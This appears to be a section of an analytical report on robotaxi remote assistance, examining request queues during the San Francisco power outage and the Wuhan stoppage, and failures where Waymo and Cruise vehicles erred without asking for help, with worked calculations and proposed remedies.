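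According to city records, the transport agency found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

### How a queue grows

If 70 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, together they can handle 140 a minute. The 30 seconds is an assumption, since Waymo has not published a figure. The agents can keep up with 130 new requests a minute, but at 200 a minute the backlog grows by 60 every minute and reaches 1,800 after half an hour. A new request then has to wait about 13 minutes.

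In general, if a requests arrive each minute and agents can clear c, then after t minutes

wait = (a − c)t / c

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 45 minutes to clear. This may help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Many cars also had to cross dark junctions on their way to park.

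The example assumes that new requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car that is waiting for an answer probably won't send another request, so the queue can't be much longer than the number of cars affected. A queue of 1,800 would require a power cut across several cities, or in one city with a much larger fleet.

If all 829 cars in San Francisco had asked for help at once, and all 70 agents had been answering at 30 seconds per request, the last car would have waited about six minutes. The number of agents alone therefore doesn't easily explain the longest delays. Answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, only some of the agents may have been available, or the answers may not have got the cars moving. The car that delayed the ambulance seems to have needed more than an answer, because city staff were asking when a Waymo field team would arrive.

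The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested another cause soon after the power cut, though he called it speculation. He wrote that companies often have inadequate systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. A poor system can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The most direct remedy is for cars to request help less often. In the example, the queue stops growing if requests fall by 30%, from 200 to 140 a minute. The cost rule also supports fewer requests when the wait is 13 minutes. But the cars then make more decisions alone. If they make 100 crossings a minute without checking with an agent, and one in 1,000 goes wrong, the fleet will make six mistakes an hour that an agent might have prevented.

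Waymo chose a version of this remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, as Jain put it in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Marking the region is better than lowering the cars' standards, because a known outage is evidence that a dark signal really is dead.

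However, the car still has to detect whether someone is directing traffic. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, and similar situations led to one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive off when an officer has told it to wait.

Cars can also share answers. If the 200 requests a minute come from 40 junctions, and each answer stays valid for a minute, agents need to answer only 40 requests a minute. Sharing answers carries the same risks as sharing reports of closed lanes, and each answer has to expire as soon as the power returns.

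Another option is to answer the most urgent requests first. Suppose 10 of the 200 requests a minute come from cars blocking a junction. If agents take these first, those cars get help almost immediately, and a new routine request waits about 14 minutes instead of 13. The extra minute is well worth it, but the company has to know which cars are in the way. If a car has not detected an ambulance behind it, its request may look routine.

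The order in which agents answer requests matters even more when cars block each other. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf during the power cut and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. If an agent helps the fifth car in a row first, that car still can't move until the cars in front do. Smith noted that this kind of jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system, but the public accounts don't explain how it ranks requests.

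Cars could also act without an answer after a time limit. With a limit of one minute, about 60 of the 200 cars that ask each minute would act alone. This is risky because their software had some doubt about the scene, and many of them would be acting while the streets were at their most chaotic. The company can reduce the risk by choosing a cautious action for each kind of request. A car might take its turn at a dark signal on a quiet street but pull over before a fast, busy junction. A car waiting to hear whether a school bus is loading should not move just because time has run out.

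Finally, the company can add staff. In the example, clearing 200 requests a minute would take 100 agents, 30 more than Waymo had on duty. Jain told supervisors that Waymo can add agents to meet demand, but his colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, KQED reported.

A company has to act quickly whichever remedy it chooses, because the queue in the example grows by 600 requests every ten minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. Cooper said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help it react sooner.

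### When the connection fails

Extra agents don't help if the cars can't reach them. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Smith raised a complete loss of wireless contact as another possible cause. This is unlikely to be the main problem, because Waymo was receiving an unusually large number of requests, but some cars may still have lost their connection.

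A lost connection is a more likely cause of a mass stoppage in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. At least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so most of the fleet may have been unaffected.

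The most specific explanation comes from iFeng's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also reports that there were several rear-end collisions and that neither the emergency button nor the back-seat phone brought effective help. The lost connection is not an official finding, but it would explain why so many cars stopped together. If the button and the phone relied on the same platform, it would also explain why passengers couldn't get help.

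Cruise had a similar problem in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, when groups of its cars stopped together after their connection failed.

Stopping in the lane may be tolerable when one car has a broken modem, because other traffic can usually get round it. When 100 cars stop in their lanes on the same main roads, they also block each other and the crews sent to retrieve them. A car that loses its connection can't detect how many others have lost theirs, so its fallback should be safe even if the whole fleet uses it at once. It should use its own sensors to reach a place where it can stop out of traffic.

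A draft Chinese national standard would require the vehicle's own system to deal with the situation if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to iFeng. Smith wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses in an active lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably only Level 3.

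Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was still suspended on July 9. Later that month, China began allowing robotaxis again after a suspension of several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

### Preparing for the next surge

Waymo's blackout update deals with dark traffic signals, but the next surge may have a different cause. On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymos blocked intersections before the company paused service at about 11 a.m., according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It isn't known whether requests for remote assistance piled up that morning.

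Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). With fewer cars on the road, fewer can get stuck or ask for help at the same time, whatever the cause. But a company can only reduce its fleet in advance if it has a forecast, which it won't have for an earthquake or a substation fire.

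Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Extra requirements for large fleets make sense because a rule that works for 50 cars can fail for 800, even with the same software.

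San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to have companies rehearse them with the city. It also wants data on the number, length and location of stops. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. That is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay, even though Waymo has since changed its system.

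A rehearsal could test those changes without endangering anyone. Waymo could send its agents simulated requests from 800 cars at dark junctions and record the longest wait, then repeat it with the mobile network down.

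## Failures in which the vehicle never asked

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars asked for help so often that the requests became a problem. The opposite mistake is harder to notice because it creates no queue. An unflagged failure is a wrong or dangerous action that a vehicle takes without first asking a human for help, even if it sends a collision alert afterwards.

### Four causes

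A vehicle may never detect the hazard. The delivery robots that smashed glass bus shelters in Chicago are a likely example. Waymo's cars may have had similar trouble with thin barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the company recalled its driving software from before November 7, 2024 because cars had hit chains and gates, though no one was injured. Waymo gave no cause in the filing, so the cars may instead have detected the chains and misjudged them.

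In a different kind of error, the software detects an object but confidently takes it for something else or predicts the wrong movement. A vehicle can also classify everything correctly and then lose track of a rule or misapply it, for instance by driving off while a police officer's order to stop is still in effect. In all these cases a person might have corrected the vehicle if it had asked for help in time, so its decision to act alone was part of the failure.

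In some crashes, the vehicle has no time to call remote assistance. The girl in Santa Monica ran out from between two stopped vehicles. In San Francisco, a Waymo waited at a four-way stop for a large truck to pass, then set off and hit a cyclist who was riding close behind it. According to Gizmodo, Waymo said the truck had hidden the cyclist and the car braked heavily once the cyclist was fully visible. No remote agent could have answered in so little time. The car could perhaps have been more cautious and waited another second for the truck to clear, but it would not have needed a human for that, and no company would have its cars call one at every four-way stop.

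### The Cruise car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph.

Cruise commissioned two investigations and published the results in January 2024. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash. The woman was under the car, but Exponent found that the software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Leaving the traffic lane would have been sensible after a minor side impact. A side camera showed the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

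After the impact, the car contacted Cruise's remote staff only to report a collision. As far as the published accounts show, it did not request guidance on whether to move, and the pull-over did not depend on a reply. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

Besides better classification, another possible remedy was a rule that a car must get a human's approval before it moves after any impact. Under that rule, the impact itself would have triggered a request, even with the wrong classification. The cost rule also supports asking in this case, because a wait would have done little harm compared with the enormous harm a wrong move could cause.

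### Two Waymos and one pickup

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, angled across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had a rider, and the damage was minor.

When Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, it explained that its two cars had wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck kept facing different directions. The company had already installed a fix between December 20 and January 12. Its public explanation doesn't mention remote assistance, so it is unknown whether either car requested it.

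Software can detect a wrong prediction like this before the collision, even if it assigned the prediction high confidence. Suppose its predictions of where a vehicle will be in one second are usually right to within half a metre. If the pickup is two metres from its predicted position ten times in a row, that is good evidence of an error in how the software is interpreting the scene. The car could then drop back and call remote assistance. Waymo has not disclosed whether its cars make this comparison.

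A warning to nearby cars might have prevented the second collision, but there were only a few minutes to send one, and a moving tow truck is harder to mark on a map than a closed lane.

### Passing stopped school buses

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Some cars then began to stop or slow for a loading school bus and drive on while its stop arm was still out. In recall 25E084, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as an obstruction and moved it.

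The feature had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. The cars had detected the bus and in many cases had begun to follow the rule before another rule overrode it, so better recognition of school buses alone would not have helped.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on September 22. The Waymo came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, past students who were getting off, and along the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. Waymo dates the first known event to the same day but says the car slowed to 5 mph before continuing. The two accounts may describe the same event or separate ones.

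Waymo did not state in the recall filing whether any of these cars had contacted a human, but it described the decision to move as the software's own, which suggests that they had not. However, a car that passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026 did request help, and the remote agent gave a wrong answer. NHTSA may therefore find more than one cause for the later passings it is investigating, and a software change to the car's priorities could not have prevented an agent's mistake.

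The repair prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it between November 5 and November 17, 2025. Soon afterwards, Austin's school district complained that five of the 19 passings it had recorded since August happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the update.

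That excuse doesn't apply to the later passings that led NHTSA to open a review of the repair on November 6, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA counts these passings from November 17, 2025, when every affected car had the new software.

Even so, the repair may have helped. Suppose NHTSA had counted 25 incidents in the ten weeks before the repair and 35 in the 25 school weeks after it. Most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.4 while the fleet was growing. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because the actual count is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays,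 and a car gets a citation only if somebody catches it.

### An officer out of sight

The crash behind recall 26E087000 happened on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The public accounts all rely on Waymo's filing. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that an officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped completely at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. According to AutoSpies, the car moved forward when the intersection looked clear and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

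Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an order while the person who gave it was out of view, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo linked only one collision to this fault. None of the accounts establishes whether the car contacted remote assistance while it was stopped at the line.

Software can handle this by storing the order separately from the officer's position. The order stays in force until an officer waves the car on or the software has good evidence that the police have left. But if the officer walks away behind a bus, a car with this memory might wait indefinitely. After, say, 15 seconds without sight of the officer, the car could call a remote agent to check whether anyone is still directing traffic, and stay where it is until the agent answers.

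Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. It has not described the new logic in enough detail to show whether a vehicle now requests remote assistance when an officer is hidden from view.

### Slowing down for flood water

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The water was too deep to drive through. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on.

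Unlike in the other cases, the software had recognised at least a possible danger, but its response was faulty. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow for such water without stopping. The company gave no reason for this design, though fear of a rear-end collision is a plausible one. The filing contains nothing about remote assistance.

An agent might not have helped much anyway, because the depth of brown water is hard to judge from a camera image. If a lane may be impassable and the car can turn round safely, it should do so without waiting for advice. An agent would be more useful for finding another route or telling the company that the road had flooded.

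Waymo responded the same day by using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall on May 6. Later that month, several Waymos still got stuck on flooded streets in Atlanta, although those streets may have been too slow for the restriction to apply.

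### Does a sure car make fewer mistakes?

A reader of the letters that seven companies sent to Markey could easily conclude that the cars are safe because they ask a person for help when they are unsure and act alone only when they are sure. None of the companies put it so directly. This reasoning assumes that a car will be unsure whenever it is about to make a serious error.

How much this assumption matters can be calculated. Let N be the number of serious errors the software would make without any help, q the share of them in which the car asks in time, and e the chance that the answer fails to prevent the error. Then

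remaining errors = N(1 − q + qe)

Suppose a fleet would make 1,000 errors without remote assistance. If the vehicles request help in 80% of those cases and agents answer 5% of the requests wrongly, 240 errors remain. Perfect agents would reduce the total only to 200, because the vehicles don't request help in the other 200 cases. If the vehicles instead requested help in 90% of cases, with the same imperfect agents, 145 errors would remain. In this example, raising the request rate to 90% prevents more errors than eliminating every agent mistake.

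Engineers naturally train the software on scenes in which cars request help, which can raise the share of errors that come without a request. If this training halves the 800 errors that come with a request and leaves the other 200 unchanged, the software has improved, but q, the share of errors that come with a request, has fallen from 80% to 67%.

The table sets out what could have prompted a request in each case, and whether the car's own collision avoidance prevented contact.

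| Case | Just before the error, the car was | Possible prompt for a request | Contact prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | stopped after an impact | the impact itself | no |
| Towed pickup, December 2023 | moving | repeated wrong predictions | no |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | stopped or slowing | two rules in conflict | no known collisions |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | slowing | water that might be impassable | does not apply |
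| Hidden officer, May 2026 | stopped | officer no longer visible | no |

These cases show that the assumption does not hold as a general rule. The Cruise software made a definite but wrong classification, and the car at the police-controlled intersection moved because the way looked clear. The flooded road shows a further gap, because detecting uncertainty protects people only if it changes what the car does. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 without recognising the closures also belong here if they sent no request beforehand.

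The cases don't show how often confident errors happen. When a vehicle requests help and gets good advice, it avoids the error and nobody files a recall. Recall files therefore overrepresent silent failures relative to successful requests.

These failures point to a common weakness. The Cruise car moved to get out of the traffic lane, and Waymo's cars passed school buses to avoid being in the way. Cities had complained loudly about robotaxis that block streets, so engineers had good reason to make the cars clear the road. But a car that treats standing still as a fault needs an exception for when it has stopped to keep a person safe.

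A company could require its cars to call remote assistance before moving again whenever they stop after an impact, on an officer's order or for a school bus, however confident their software is. This would usually add little delay because the car has already stopped. If each of the 3,067 cars in the school bus recall met two loading buses a day and an agent spent 30 seconds on each, the calls would take about 51 hours of work a day. If the buses ran for four hours in total, Waymo would need about 13 more agents during those hours. The agents would still make mistakes, as one did in Austin.

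Anomaly detectors would catch few of these errors, since a school bus and a police officer are both familiar sights.

### Whether collision avoidance is enough

Defenders of robotaxis can reply that remote assistance was never meant to prevent crashes. The car's sensors and brakes do that, in a fraction of the time any human would need. Waymo made a similar point in the school bus filing, writing that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors that detect pedestrians remained "fully functional" as its cars drove past the buses.

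The reply is right about the last second before an impact, and the overall crash record gives it some support. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to TecnoAndroid. If that figure is accurate, it already includes crashes caused by failures the vehicle didn't flag, so such crashes can't be common enough to cancel the advantage. But the claim is the company's own, and a crash rate leaves out near misses.

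Collision avoidance is weaker where the car can't see. If a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs about 25 feet to stop from 20 mph and less than 3 feet from 5 mph. A child who steps out from in front of a bus, 10 feet ahead of the car, would be safe from the slower car but not the faster one. Traffic law makes everyone stop for a loading bus because drivers can't see the child in time, and a car's sensors can't see through a bus either. If cars have passed loading buses a limited number of times without harming anyone, that is weak evidence that the next pass will be harmless.

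Collision avoidance is even less help in the other cases. It depends on much of the same software that makes the original mistake. Waymo's cars predicted the wrong path for the pickup, so nothing triggered braking until it was too late. Cruise's car could not avoid a woman it was no longer tracking. A collision-avoidance system also cannot steer around flood water that covers the whole road.

Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. That comparison is fair to the company, because five human drivers passed the bus in Austin on January 12. But human drivers make these mistakes independently, while every Waymo with the same software may repeat the same mistake at the next bus.

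So onboard collision avoidance is mainly responsible for preventing crashes, and remote assistance can't replace it. But silent errors can still cause harm. In two of the five cases in the table, a stopped car moved and then hurt someone or hit something, and in both an agent would have had time to look.

### How companies find silent failures

When a car makes an error without requesting assistance, its company has no immediate reason to review what the car did. The company has to find the error later, in its records or through somebody else.

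Waymo's school bus chronology partly shows how the company searched for these failures internally. Staff identified the first known event, on September 22, 2025, through "field monitoring". In October, engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with extended stop arms, and found the cause. Waymo doesn't explain the method, but a company could search stored drives for every time a car passed an object labelled as a school bus while its arm was out. It could then compare the rate before and after each software release to find which release had introduced the problem.

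Such a search works only if the logs record the stop arm. If the car never detected it, the company has to reprocess the recording with slower, more accurate software or have people review it. Having a recording helps because the software can also use what the cameras captured two seconds later. A company can also run its newest software over old drives and review the scenes in which that software would have acted differently.

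Outsiders found many of the school bus cases. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded them, according to Good Morning America. NHTSA opened its first investigation on October 17 because of a media report, and noted that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably had similar incidents before. On November 24, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later. Waymo had already finished installing the fix, so the pressure probably affected the public record more than the cars.

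Collisions come to regulators' attention more routinely, through mandatory crash reports. NHTSA opened its investigation of the Santa Monica crash on January 28, 2026, five days after it happened, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists such a report as the reason. No report is required when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

Once a company knows about a failure, it can recreate the scene in simulation and vary the details. For the hidden officer, engineers could block the car's view for one second, then for 20, and have a different officer wave the car on. This can reveal related errors before they happen on a street, but only in the variations engineers think to test. Waymo validated its school bus fix before installing it, but the passings continued.

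Delay is risky when a whole fleet shares the fault. Waymo started its repair 44 days after the first known school bus event. At the rate NHTSA gave, its cars drove more than 12 million miles in that time. The public usually learns about the fault even later. Waymo filed the recall over police hand signals on November 19, 2026, more than six months after the crash and 13 days after completing the update.

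### Why nobody outside can calculate a miss rate

The miss rate is the share of necessary requests that a car fails to send:

miss rate = unflagged failures / (unflagged failures + requests that prevented a failure)

Neither quantity on the right is public. Companies don't publish how many requests their cars send or how many of those requests prevented an error. The number of unflagged failures isn't public either. NHTSA's total for school buses is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny, and the published counts measure different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in recall 25E084, Austin's schools recorded 19 passings, and Atlanta's recorded six.

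Dividing Austin's 1.5 passings a week by the fleet's two million miles a week would give a meaningless rate, one passing per 1.3 million miles, because the passings come from one city and the miles from all of them. Most of those miles were also driven nowhere near a loading school bus. The useful denominator is the number of times a Waymo met such a bus, which the company has not published. A city without cameras on its buses would also record fewer passings even if the cars drove no better there.

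Even a complete list of failures would not be enough to identify those in which the vehicle never asked for help, because the files rarely record whether it did. The public knows about the question and answer in Austin only because the NTSB investigated. NHTSA's recall form has a line for any warning that can occur before a defect shows itself, such as a noise or a dashboard light in an ordinary car. For a robotaxi, that line would be a natural place to state whether the vehicle had requested help, but Waymo left it empty in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction.

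A regulator with access to company logs could do better by comparing two lists of the same kind of failure. Suppose Waymo's log search found 30 school bus passings in a city, the bus cameras found 19, and 15 appeared on both lists. The cameras caught half of the passings on Waymo's list. If they also caught half of all passings, the total would be about 38, four more than the 34 on the combined list. The logs would then show which cars in the 34 known passings had requested remote assistance first. This method assumes that the two searches miss different things. Both the bus camera and the car's software might miss a passing in fog, so the true total could be higher.
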